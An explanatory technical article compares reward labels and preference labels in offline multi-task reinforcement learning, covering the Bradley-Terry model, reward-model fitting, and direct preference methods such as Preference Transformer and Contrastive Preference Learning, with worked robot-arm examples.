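# Preference labels versus reward labels in offline multi-task reinforcement learning

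## What are reward labels and preference labels in offline multi-task learning?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. The policy does not act in the world until training is over, which suits fields such as robotics, driving and health care, where trial and error is expensive or puts people at risk. The recordings alone do not show which behaviour was good, so someone has to add that information, commonly as reward labels or preference labels. A reward label is a number attached to one recorded step. A preference label is a judgement of which of two recorded segments (short runs of consecutive states and actions) is better. In a multi-task dataset, each label also belongs to a task, because a movement that is useful for one task may be useless for another.

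### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a segment or an episode. Over whole episodes, researchers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ so that later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

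Two value functions help in finding it. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses the rest. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action can have a negative advantage without lowering the reward at that step. When a robot arm lets go of a half-open drawer, its reward may not drop, because the drawer stays where it is. Letting go still has a negative advantage, because the arm must now find the handle again.

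### Learning from a fixed dataset

A policy can do better than the recorded behaviour only by departing from it, and the data contain little evidence about what happens when it does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the central difficulty of the field. How well a policy can be learned depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the data include the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take. If the data contain no high-reward behaviour, the learner may have no way to discover it.

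Mistakes also compound. Levine and colleagues give the example of a learner that copies correct actions and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states. Over an episode of $H$ steps, its mistakes can grow in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake may lead to states that are not in the data, where the learner makes more mistakes. If the learner could visit those states and receive correct actions for them, the growth would fall to $H\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, $H^2\epsilon$ is 100 and $H\epsilon$ is 1.

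Ordinary Q-learning has a further problem offline. It trains $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, but it chooses that action from a set that includes actions missing from the dataset. It therefore tends to choose actions that the network overrates. The common remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low values to behaviour that the dataset covers poorly.

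*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes value estimates pessimistic by adding a term to the training loss that pushes Q-values down for actions outside the dataset and up for recorded ones. With a suitable weight on this term, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. This pessimism hurts performance on poor data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in tests on two simulated walking robots, performance fell as the share of random recordings rose.

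Implicit Q-learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates an unrecorded action in the first place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out its three components:

1. Fit $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error, which has weight $\tau$ where $Q$ lies above $V$ and $1-\tau$ where it lies below.
2. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state.
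3. Train the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those of high advantage.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the fitted $V$ is the average Q-value of the recorded actions at $\tau = 0.5$ and approaches their highest Q-value as $\tau$ approaches 1. If half the recorded actions in some state have a Q-value of 1 and the other half 0, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.7 at $\tau = 0.7$.

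Both algorithms need a reward for every recorded step, and they work the same way whether the reward comes from a formula, a person or a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on preference labels to assign a reward to each step. Many preference methods use a reward model, and others train the policy directly on the preference labels.

### One dataset, two tasks

A multi-task dataset holds recordings of several tasks, and the goal is to train one policy that can do whichever task it receives as an input. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) treats each task as its own Markov decision process. The tasks share their states and actions, but their rewards, transitions and starting positions may differ. The task-conditioned policy is $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, where $z$ identifies the task, and training maximises the expected return averaged over tasks. With two tasks,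 $z$ can be (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other.

For example, a robot arm might work at a bench with a drawer and a push button. Some of its recordings come from attempts to open the drawer and others from attempts to press the button. The table shows three segments of four steps each, with made-up rewards between 0 and 1 for both tasks.

| Segment | What the arm does | Drawer rewards | Drawer return | Button rewards | Button return |
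|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grips the handle and pulls the drawer open | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | Passes the handle and presses the button | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 2.6 |
| C | Grips the handle, then slips off | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 |

The same segments can have preference labels instead. On the drawer task, A is better than C, and C is better than B. On the button task, B is better than A and C, which are nearly equal. C is ahead of A by 0.2, but the arm stays far from the button in both, so a person would probably call it a tie. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) label a preference 0 or 1, depending on which segment is preferred, and a tie 0.5. The table has 24 reward labels, but three segments make only three pairs, so the two tasks together have six preference labels.

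Segment B comes from a button recording, but it also has drawer rewards. Adding them is an example of relabelling, which lets data from one task help train another. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that learns to make a soup with onions and carrots from recordings of two other soups, one with onions and meat and the other with carrots and cucumbers. To relabel by formula, a computer must be able to calculate the drawer reward from button recordings. With preferences, either someone has to compare the segments again, this time judging them on the drawer task, or a reward model for the drawer has to give sensible values on them.

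### The Bradley-Terry model

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by making each preference a matter of probability. Kaufmann and colleagues give it in this form, where $R(\sigma)$ is the return of segment $\sigma$ and $\succ$ means "preferred to":

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(\sigma^2) - R(\sigma^1)\right)}$$

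The predicted preference depends only on the difference in return, much as the predicted winner of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings. On the drawer task, A has a return of 2.2 and C has 1.2, so the difference is 1.0 and the probability that a labeller prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is 0.86. For the near tie on the button task, the model predicts that a labeller prefers C with probability 0.55.

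These figures depend on the unit of reward. If every reward in the table were ten times as large, A's lead over C would be 10 and the probability would exceed 0.9999, which is too high for a human judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however wide the gap in reward.

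### Origins

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled it up to deep networks in 2017. Their method was online, meaning that people compared clips of the policy's behaviour while it practised simulated robot tasks and Atari games. The clips were one to two seconds long. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the policy trained on the reward model's output. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. When the researchers used only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. The researchers concluded that feedback should in general continue while the policy learns.

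Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, nevertheless moved the whole procedure offline. They took the segments to be compared from a fixed dataset, trained a reward model on the answers, relabelled the recordings with it and ran an offline algorithm on the result. The Pong failure need not occur offline, because offline algorithms try to keep the policy close to the data, whereas the Pong policy could reach situations that were not in the early clips. Their fuller account, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), describes recordings of a point that moves between random places in a maze. They used these recordings and a small number of human preferences to train a policy that circles the maze anticlockwise, although no recorded segment shows a complete circuit.

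### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Many experiments compare training on the true reward, which is the function a benchmark uses to score policies, with training on preferences that a program derives from it. This program, called a scripted labeller, adds up the true rewards in each of two segments and picks the segment with the larger sum. On the button task, it would rank C above A because of that 0.2. These preferences contain no information beyond the true reward, and they omit the size of each difference. The reward-trained policy also learns from the same function that later scores it. For both reasons, researchers usually treat its score as an upper reference and measure how close the preference-trained policy comes to it. Christiano and colleagues described their aim as nearly matching the reward-trained policy rather than outperforming it.

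With 1,400 scripted labels, however, their method did slightly better on the simulated robot tasks than training on the true reward, so that reference is not a strict upper bound. They suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

Comparing a hand-written reward with human preferences is a different experiment, because the person may want something that the formula leaves out. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated robot called Ant was standing upright. The human labels clearly outperformed scripted ones, even though the reward formula had its own bonus for staying upright. Human labels did worse on the game Qbert, where the policy trained on them never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Kim and colleagues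 made this kind of comparison offline by training implicit Q-learning on the benchmark's task reward, and then on rewards learned from human preferences. A performance gap between the two can come from human error, from the form of the label, or from a difference between what the person wants and what the formula rewards. If the policies are scored with the benchmark's own reward, that last difference counts against the human labels.

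Whether people should rate or compare is a separate question, and testing it requires changing only what the same person is asked to do, such as marking one segment out of ten or choosing the better of two. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a rating has no fixed point of reference, while in a comparison each segment is judged against the other. They add that each comparison conveys relatively little information. People can also supply reward labels step by step, for instance by drawing a curve of the reward over time while they watch a recording.

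In one experiment in the 2017 paper, the researchers fitted the reward model to each segment's exact return, supplied by a program, instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the scale of rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari. The result concerns how well a network learns from the two kinds of target, and is not quite a test of ratings because no person rated anything.

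### Meta-World and D4RL

Meta-World, one of two test suites that recur in this field, simulates a robot arm with 50 tasks, such as opening a drawer. Each action consists of four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for its fingers. In the MT10 and MT50 sets, one policy has to handle 10 tasks or all 50. The measure is the success rate, which is the share of test episodes in which the arm completes its task, averaged over tasks. Meta-World is a simulator, not a dataset, so offline researchers have to obtain or make their own data, and results from two papers may be based on different datasets.

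Meta-World's hand-written rewards also have two versions. On the pick-and-place task, the reward at success is about 1,200 in the older version and 10 in the newer one. McLean and colleagues trained existing online methods on both versions, and one method's success rate on MT10 was 26.2 per cent with the older rewards and 73.6 per cent with the newer. A "reward-trained" score on Meta-World therefore means little unless the reward version is known.

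D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets with rewards included. Some contain recordings of simulated walking robots, and others come from mazes. In its Maze2D data an agent travels to randomly generated goals, and Shin and colleagues count this as multi-task data. Papers report a normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

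A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, but a policy can score above 100. Kim and colleagues report 107.75 for implicit Q-learning with the task reward on one walking dataset. A high score doesn't always mean the labels are good, because on many D4RL datasets a policy trained with every reward set to zero does about as well.

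## How is a policy learned from preference labels?

Two-stage methods fit a reward model to the preferences, use it to relabel the recordings, and then run an offline algorithm, as Shin and colleagues did in the offline setting. Direct methods fit a value function or the policy itself to the preferences, without a separate reward model. Both usually start from a few hundred labelled pairs and a much larger set of unlabelled recordings.

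### Fitting a reward model

Adding the outputs of the reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ along a segment gives a predicted return, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two predicted returns into a probability $\hat P$ that the labeller prefers one segment. The label $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the labeller chose $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimises the cross-entropy between labels and predictions:

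$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)} \left[\, y \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y) \log \hat P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) \right]$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. When people label a pair as a tie, the loss pushes the two predicted returns closer together.

To work through the drawer task by hand, suppose the reward model is a table with three entries: $u$ for a step spent reaching for the handle, $v$ for a step spent pulling it, and $w$ for a step spent away from it.

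| Segment | Steps | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| A | reach, pull, pull, pull | $u + 3v$ |
| C | reach, pull, away, away | $u + v + 2w$ |
| B | reach, away, away, away | $u + 3w$ |

The labels are A over C, C over B, and A over B, and the corresponding differences in predicted return are $2(v-w)$, $v-w$ and $3(v-w)$. All three entries start at 0, so every predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 2.08. The slope of the loss is $-3$ for $v$ and $+3$ for $w$, so one gradient step of size 0.1 raises $v$ to 0.3 and lowers $w$ to $-0.3$. The predicted probabilities are now 0.77 for A over C, 0.65 for C over B and 0.86 for A over B, and the loss falls to 0.85. The entry $u$ stays at 0 because each segment has exactly one reaching step, so $u$ cancels out of every comparison.

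More gradient steps would widen the gap between $v$ and $w$ indefinitely, because these labels never conflict and a wider gap always lowers the loss. Many implementations therefore pass the output through a function such as tanh, which keeps each reward between $-1$ and 1. The gap then cannot exceed 2, and the predicted probability of C over B cannot exceed about 0.88. Disagreement among labellers also limits the gap. If C against B were the only labelled pair and three out of four people preferred C, the loss would be lowest at $v - w = \ln 3$, or about 1.10, where the predicted probability is 0.75.

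Researchers also commonly train several reward models from different random initial weights and average their outputs to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a different random resample of the labelled pairs.

The finished model then relabels the whole dataset with rewards. For example, if the arm in an unlabelled recording reaches, pulls twice and loses the handle, the offline algorithm receives rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and $-0.3$, based on the entries above.

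In practice, it is difficult to know when to stop training the reward model. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) found that training it for too few or too many steps made the final policy worse. Finding the right number usually means holding back some of the labelled pairs, the expensive part of the data, as a check.

### Preference Transformer

The reward model described so far looks only at the current state and action, and every step of a segment counts equally. Kim and colleagues doubted both assumptions. A person who watches a clip remembers what happened earlier in it, and a single moment, such as a fall, can settle the judgement. Their Preference Transformer replaces the predicted return with a weighted sum over the $H$ steps of the segment:

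$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

A causal transformer produces one vector for each step $t$ from all states and actions up to that step, and the reward $\hat r_t$ is a linear function of that vector. A bidirectional attention layer then compares every step in the segment with every other. The weight $w_t$ is the average attention that step $t$ receives, so it depends on the whole segment, and the weights add up to 1. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before.

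To relabel a recording, the network takes the last $H$ steps and outputs $\hat r_t$. The weights are not used for relabeling. Hejna and Sadigh point out that these rewards depend on history, which is inconsistent with the offline algorithm's assumption that reward depends only on the current state and action.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with their own preference labels and implicit Q-learning. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to navigate a maze, the method scored 49.4 on average, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary reward model. They also used 300 comparisons to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do double backflips. An ordinary reward model failed at this, which makes sense because the reward depends on how many times the robot has turned.

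The evidence from walking robots is weaker. Kim and colleagues report an average score of 83.7 over four datasets, against 62.4 for the ordinary reward model. Hejna and Sadigh then averaged 87.8 on those datasets with an ordinary reward model trained on the same human labels, after tuning it more carefully and adding randomly cropped segments to its training data. The ordinary model's score on hopper-medium-replay, a set of mixed-quality Hopper recordings, rose from 11.6 to 70.2. They did not repeat the AntMaze comparison. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) left AntMaze out of their tests because of what they call a crucial bug in its code. The double backflip is therefore clearer evidence that history can matter.

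### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh's own method drops the reward network. For a fixed policy, the reward function determines the Q-values, and the Q-values also determine the reward function. Rearranging the usual equation for $Q$ gives the implied reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 5.0 and leads to a state $s'$ worth 5.0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is 0.5. Inverse Preference Learning puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry model and trains $Q$ on the labelled pairs, with a penalty on large implied rewards:

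$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \mathcal{L}(r_Q) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

Training alternates between fitting $Q$ to the labels and updating $V$ as in implicit Q-learning. Each update to $V$ changes the implied rewards, so $Q$ must be fitted to the labels again. Once both have converged, the policy is trained on the resulting advantages, also as in implicit Q-learning.

The penalty is essential because adding the same constant to every reward changes the Q-values but not the Bradley-Terry probabilities for segments of equal length. Without the penalty, the Q-values can keep rising. Setting $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty, lowered the score on hopper-medium-replay from 73.6 to 10.4.

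Like the two-stage pipeline, Inverse Preference Learning assumes that people compare returns. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, the method converges to the best policy for the reward function that minimises the penalised preference loss. It uses one network fewer than the two-stage pipeline and doesn't need that network's settings. With about 14,000 parameters, a two-stage method did worse than Inverse Preference Learning, and it came close only with more than twice as many.

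Hejna and Sadigh also compared Inverse Preference Learning with the two-stage method on single Meta-World tasks with scripted labels, taking the peak of each learning curve. With 500 labelled pairs, the two-stage method had higher success rates at opening a drawer (65.9 per cent against 62.1) and pressing a button (66.0 against 53.3). With 4,000 pairs, Inverse Preference Learning did better at both the drawer task (96.6 against 94.6) and the button task (90.2 against 78.3). Inverse Preference Learning's scores usually varied less between runs, but on some walking datasets they peaked early and then declined. Hejna and Sadigh suggest this happens because the implied reward and the policy both keep changing during training.

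### Contrastive Preference Learning

Suppose the true reward is 1 when the drawer is fully open and 0 otherwise. In one segment the arm pulls the drawer halfway, and in another it moves away from the handle. Both returns are 0, so a model that predicts preferences from returns gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, although a person would clearly prefer the pull. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes instead that people compare the sums of advantages under the optimal policy. Moving away has a negative advantage because it delays opening the drawer.

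This assumption leads to a loss that contains only the policy. The derivation uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy also earns a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$. There, the advantage of an action under the best policy $\pi^*$ equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The method replaces advantages with log-probabilities and gives each segment the score

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

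With $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp S(\sigma^+)}{\exp S(\sigma^+) + \exp \lambda S(\sigma^-)}\right]$$

In a simple case, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are all 1 and each segment has two steps. If the policy gives each preferred action a probability of 0.6 and each rejected action 0.2, the predicted probability of the preference is $0.36/(0.36+0.04)$, or 0.9. Training is therefore a form of classification and needs no value function. Given unlimited labels that follow the advantage assumption, the best policy minimizes the loss with $\lambda = 1$.

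When $\lambda = 1$, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is a problem when data is limited. A policy with scores of $-2$ and $-3$ has the same loss as one with $-12$ and $-13$, although the second gives far less probability to anything in the recordings. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 gives the two policies different losses. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the difference $S(\sigma^+) - \lambda S(\sigma^-)$ is $-0.5$ for the first policy and $-5.5$ for the second, so the first has the lower loss. The method builds in pessimism this way, following An and colleagues.

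*Contrastive Preference Learning* reports that, in experiments on six Meta-World tasks, its method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while training 1.6 times as fast, and did better on five of the six when each segment appeared in many comparisons. These tests favoured the method because the labels followed its own assumption about how people choose. The labels came from the estimated advantages of an expert policy with a 100 per cent success rate.

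In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that the method treats every segment as if the best policy had produced it. If a poor policy produced the segment, the outcome may be bad because of what that policy did next, and the learner can mistake this for chance in the environment. They instead label each segment with the policy that produced it and score actions by what that policy went on to achieve. Many offline datasets do not record which policy produced each segment.

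### Learning from similarity

Two other direct methods rely on similarity to preferred behaviour. An and colleagues assume that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment than like the rejected one. Their Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization measures the average distance between the policy's actions $\tilde a$ and the $k$ recorded actions of a segment:

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \left\lVert \tilde a - a_t \right\rVert$$

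Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^+))}{\exp(-d(\pi,\sigma^+)) + \exp(-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-))}\right]$$

with $\lambda$ again between 0 and 1. No reward or advantage appears anywhere. The price is a crude division of credit. In the comparison of A with C, the rejected segment C includes a perfectly good grip on the handle, and the objective pushes the policy away from that grip as well as from the slip. Other pairs, or the pull towards A's similar grip, have to make up for it.

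Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, assume that people judge each trajectory by its closeness to an ideal one. In their method, Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization, an encoder turns a trajectory into a vector $z$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from that vector. Neither step needs labels. The preference labels then train a target vector $z^*$, which stands for the ideal trajectory, through the loss

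$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\lVert z^* - z^+ \rVert - \lVert z^* - z^- \rVert + m,\ 0\right)\right]$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected trajectories, and $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 1 and the distances are 2.5 for the preferred trajectory and 3 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.5. It falls to 0 once the preferred trajectory is closer by at least 1. The loss also adjusts the encoder. At test time the policy receives $z^*$.

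This works only if the policy behaves sensibly when given a vector that belongs to no recorded trajectory. It did in tests on nine walking datasets with scripted labels, where the average score was 79.7 with $z^*$ and 64.7 with the vector of the best recorded trajectory.

Both groups report better results than Preference Transformer with human labels, but the size of the lead depends on which score is used for Preference Transformer. On hopper-medium-replay, An and colleagues scored 73.2, compared with 59.7 in their own measurement of Preference Transformer and the 84.5 that Kim and colleagues had reported for it. Kang and colleagues scored 93.1 on the same dataset, but their policy was a transformer that reads past steps, so the choice of network may account for part of the lead. *Beyond Reward* gives a closer comparison by pairing a learned reward with a similar transformer policy. With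 scripted labels, that combination averaged 75.9 over the nine datasets, about four points below the direct method.

### Using the unlabelled recordings

The methods differ most in what they do with the large unlabelled part of the dataset.

| Method | What the labelled pairs train | What the unlabelled recordings add |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pipeline | The reward model | After relabelling, they train the value functions and the policy |
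| Inverse Preference Learning | $Q$, through the implied rewards | They help train $V$ and the policy, and the penalty on implied rewards covers them |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | The policy | They can pretrain the policy by imitation |
| Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization | A preference predictor | They train the policy, on pairs that the predictor has labelled |
| Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization | The encoder and $z^*$ | They train the encoder and the policy |

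An and colleagues use a preference predictor, a classifier that takes two segments and outputs the probability that a person prefers one over the other. It labels random pairs from the unlabelled data, and the policy trains on the predicted winner of each pair, without the predictor's confidence. The policy therefore still learns from the human labels through a learned model, although that model gives no rewards to single steps. An and colleagues found that the predictor could give very different answers for two segments that overlapped almost completely, so they added a term that keeps its output near 0.5 for such pairs.

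In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, pretraining used only the segments from the labelled pairs. It helped in some cases and hurt in others.

A value function can also join recordings. If one recording shows an arm moving from the bench to a drawer handle, and another shows an arm starting at the handle and pulling the drawer open, the high value of the open drawer passes back through both. Inverse Preference Learning and the two-stage pipeline with implicit Q-learning can both do this. The other three methods have no step that passes value from one recording to another.

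### Is a separate reward model worth having?

Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model is a bottleneck, because one number per step can hold less information about the task than a vector such as $z$. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument for language models. A reward model is a function of the preference data, and processing data cannot add information to it (the data processing inequality). Having the policy generate new text for the reward model to score adds no information about human preferences either.

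They also prove that the two routes can produce the same policy. If the reward of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities that some policy gives to its words, each policy corresponds to one reward function. When the reward model can represent exactly these functions and training always finds the best fit, fitting a reward and then optimising a policy for it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. This holds however many labels there are and whatever they cover.

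In practice, training a policy directly on preference labels gives different results from training a reward model first and then using it to train the policy. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares the two methods on writing summaries, with the same preference data, starting model and loss function. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, direct training won 49.7 per cent of comparisons, or 52.2 per cent after twice as much training, and the two-stage method won 56.1 per cent. With 2.8 billion parameters, direct training won 54.9 per cent and the two-stage method won 60.8 per cent.

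Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that, for many problems, a reward is easier to learn than a policy because checking an answer is simpler than producing one. On the drawer task, a reward can be as simple as how far the drawer is open, while a policy must specify how to move the arm from every position. A limited number of labels may be enough to find the simple reward, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Direct training must use the same labels to search all policies. The researchers found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they examined.

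The explanation only partly applies to offline control. A language model can generate new text, and the effect of adding a word is known exactly. An offline learner cannot try new behaviour, so its reward model can score only recorded behaviour, and the learner must also infer the effects of each action from the recordings. The argument about lost information concerns only the preference labels, but the two-stage pipeline also learns from unlabelled recordings, which show how the world responds to actions. A direct method that trains only on the labelled pairs avoids the bottleneck but loses that information.

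## What can each kind of label reveal in principle?

Preference labels depend only on differences in return, so they cannot reveal a constant $c$ added to the reward of every step when segments have equal length. Reward labels include this constant because they give the level of each reward.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term feasible set for all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. A large feasible set does no harm if every function in it leads to the same best policy. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, make this point about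 uniform shifts in return for a setting where every episode has exactly $H$ steps.

### When episodes can end early

The reward model fitted by hand earlier gives each step 0 for reaching, 0.3 for pulling and $-0.3$ for being away from the handle. Suppose an episode ends when the drawer opens, or after ten steps if it never does. The arm can open the drawer in four steps, one reaching and three pulling, or stay away from the handle for all ten.

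| Constant added to every step | Return for opening at once (4 steps) | Return for staying away (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-3.1$ | $-13.0$ |
| 0 | 0.9 | $-3.0$ |
| $+1$ | 4.9 | 7.0 |

All three reward functions predict the same preferences for any two segments of equal length. But with the constant $c$ at $+1$, staying away has the higher return, because the arm collects 0.7 per step for more steps. This is true whenever $c$ is above 0.65.

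If an episode ends in failure, the danger is instead a negative shift, which can make early failure the best outcome. Suppose a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and the robot receives a reward of 0.3 for each upright step and $-0.3$ for the step in which it falls. Ten upright steps have a return of 3. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, those ten steps have a return of $-7$, while falling on the first step has a return of $-1.3$, so the robot does best by falling immediately.

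Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. The loss under a given reward function is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return. If $c$ can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1 and the arm has only the two plans in the table, opening the drawer can lose up to 2.1 and staying away can lose up to 9.9, so the method chooses opening the drawer. The method needs some limit on $c$ because both losses are unbounded without one.

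Better labels can also remove the ambiguity. If people compare whole episodes of different lengths, the difference in return includes $c$ times the difference in length. In the table, opening leads by 3.9 when $c$ is 0 and trails by 2.1 when $c$ is 1, so the two reward functions predict different answers. Another option is to pad short episodes with "finished" steps that have their own reward.

### Noise shows the size of a difference

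If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the learner knows the probability $q$ that a labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$, it can solve for the difference in return:

$$R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0) = \ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A preference probability of 0.73 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.0, but a labeller who never errs reveals only the order. In Lazzati and Metelli's list of feedback types, a known probability restricts the feasible set to reward functions with exactly that difference, while a noise-free preference rules out only those that reverse the order. The disagreements and mistakes that make single labels unreliable therefore let a learner measure the difference.

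The gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the arm can grip carefully, which always leads to segment C, or grab quickly, which leads to A half the time and to B half the time. If the drawer returns are 2.2 for A, 1.2 for C and 0.4 for B, grabbing quickly is slightly better, with an average return of 1.3. If C's return were 1.5, gripping carefully would be better, but the three segments would still rank in the same order, so noise-free comparisons of them cannot show which action is better. Noisy comparisons can, because people would prefer A to C 73 per cent of the time if C's return were 1.2 and 67 per cent if it were 1.5.

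Within one task, multiplying every reward by ten does not change which option is better. The scale of the rewards can matter, however, when a learner combines rewards from several tasks.

Noise in preference labels reveals little about the size of a return difference when that difference is large. A difference of 10 gives a preference probability of about 0.99995, so the labeller picks the worse segment about once in 22,000 comparisons. At a difference of 20, this happens about once in 485 million. A few hundred labels would almost certainly look identical in the two cases. The labels then show that one segment is much better, but the estimate of how much better comes from the limits on the reward model's output or from other pairs.

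All of this depends on labelling errors following the assumed model. If an inattentive labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time, a learner that ignores this will treat the random answers as evidence that the returns are close.

### One score for a whole trajectory

A third kind of label helps to separate two disadvantages of preferences. A preference covers many steps at once, and it gives an order instead of a number. A score for a whole trajectory has only the first disadvantage. Ren and Xie prove guarantees for scores and for preferences under nearly the same assumptions:

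- Every episode has $H$ steps, and each step's true reward lies between 0 and 1.
- The $n$ trajectories are independent and come from one behaviour policy, which chooses actions from the current state and step alone.
- The set of candidate reward functions includes the true one.
- The set of candidate value functions can closely represent the value of every policy under consideration, and also the result of a one-step value update under any candidate reward.
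- The score lies between 0 and $H$ and is correct on average.

The number $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states, actions and steps, of how often the best policy takes that action in that state at that step to how often the behaviour policy does. If the best policy grips the handle at step 3 in 80 per cent of episodes and the behaviour policy does so in 10 per cent, $C$ is at least 8.

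Their algorithm fits a reward function $r$ and a value function together. The reward part of its loss is the average of

$$\left(Y - \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\right)^2$$

where $Y$ is the score. The value function must agree with the fitted rewards and the recorded transitions. Among the combinations that fit the data well, the algorithm favours those in which the current policy looks worst compared with the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and repeats the process. The two-stage pipeline fits its reward model once, whereas this method chooses the reward function again in every round, so pessimism applies to the reward as well as to the values.

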